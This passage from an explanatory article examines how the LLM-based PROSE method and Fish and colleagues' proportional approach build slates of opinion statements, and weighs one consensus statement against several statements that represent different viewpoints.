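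GPT-4o, rather than people, scored these slates, using a different and more expensive prompt from the one inside PROSE. In a check against real Polis votes from 51 users, this prompt gave a higher average score to the statements a user had supported than to those they had opposed for 84% of users. That is reasonable evidence that the scores track opinion, but a weaker test than the abortion trial. The complaint figures probably also make PROSE look better than it is, because the sampled statements came from its own drafts, most of which it had already rejected for lack of support.

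The word budget also didn't get rid of repetition. The Bowling Green slate has 19 statements, six of them about traffic, and one of the birth control slates ends with the single word "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues trace this to the order of the search. When a long statement narrowly misses the highest rating level, a short one is selected and takes some of the long one's supporters, leaving too few for the long one to be selected.

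### One statement or several?

Whether common ground appears on a slate depends on the slate's size. For the ten people in the earlier example, the process of Fish and colleagues gives these results:

| Statements | People per statement | Slate | Ratings of own statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | C | ten 3s |
| 2 | 5 | A, C | five 6s, five 3s |
| 5 | 2 | A three times, B twice | ten 6s |

With five statements, the slate matches the sixty–forty split exactly but omits C, the only statement that everyone can tolerate. Giving C one of the five places would violate the guarantee, because at least two people who share a favourite would not get that favourite, and two people are enough for a complaint.

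Fish and colleagues chose this deliberately because they want each statement to express a whole viewpoint. They also considered axioms that add up each person's ratings across the slate. With two people, those axioms would prefer two statements that both people rate 2 to two more specific statements, where each person rates one 3 and the other 0. They expected this to produce vague, inoffensive statements that reveal little about what people think.

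A slate therefore suits a reader who wants to know what positions people hold and how common they are. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists representing diverse perspectives without "collapsing them into false consensus" as a research priority, and a slate does this because it doesn't claim that people agree. But a group can't adopt five statements that contradict one another. Someone still has to choose among them or negotiate, and an official could quote only the one she likes.

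A slate can also make people look more divided than they are. Only one statement on the abortion slate calls for education to prevent unwanted pregnancies, so a reader might think only one group supports it. But many people matched to the pro-choice statements may well support it too.

A single statement gives a group something to sign, but it may leave out everything people care about. Even a statement in the proportional veto core may have nobody's approval. A single statement is most useful when people must act together and would accept a partial agreement.

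Organisers could publish a slate and also ask everyone to rate one further statement that tries to express what the groups share. If supporters of every statement on the slate rated it well, it would be common ground that the slate had left out. If they rated it as poorly as the opponents of abortion rated the pro-choice statements, the slate alone would be more accurate.
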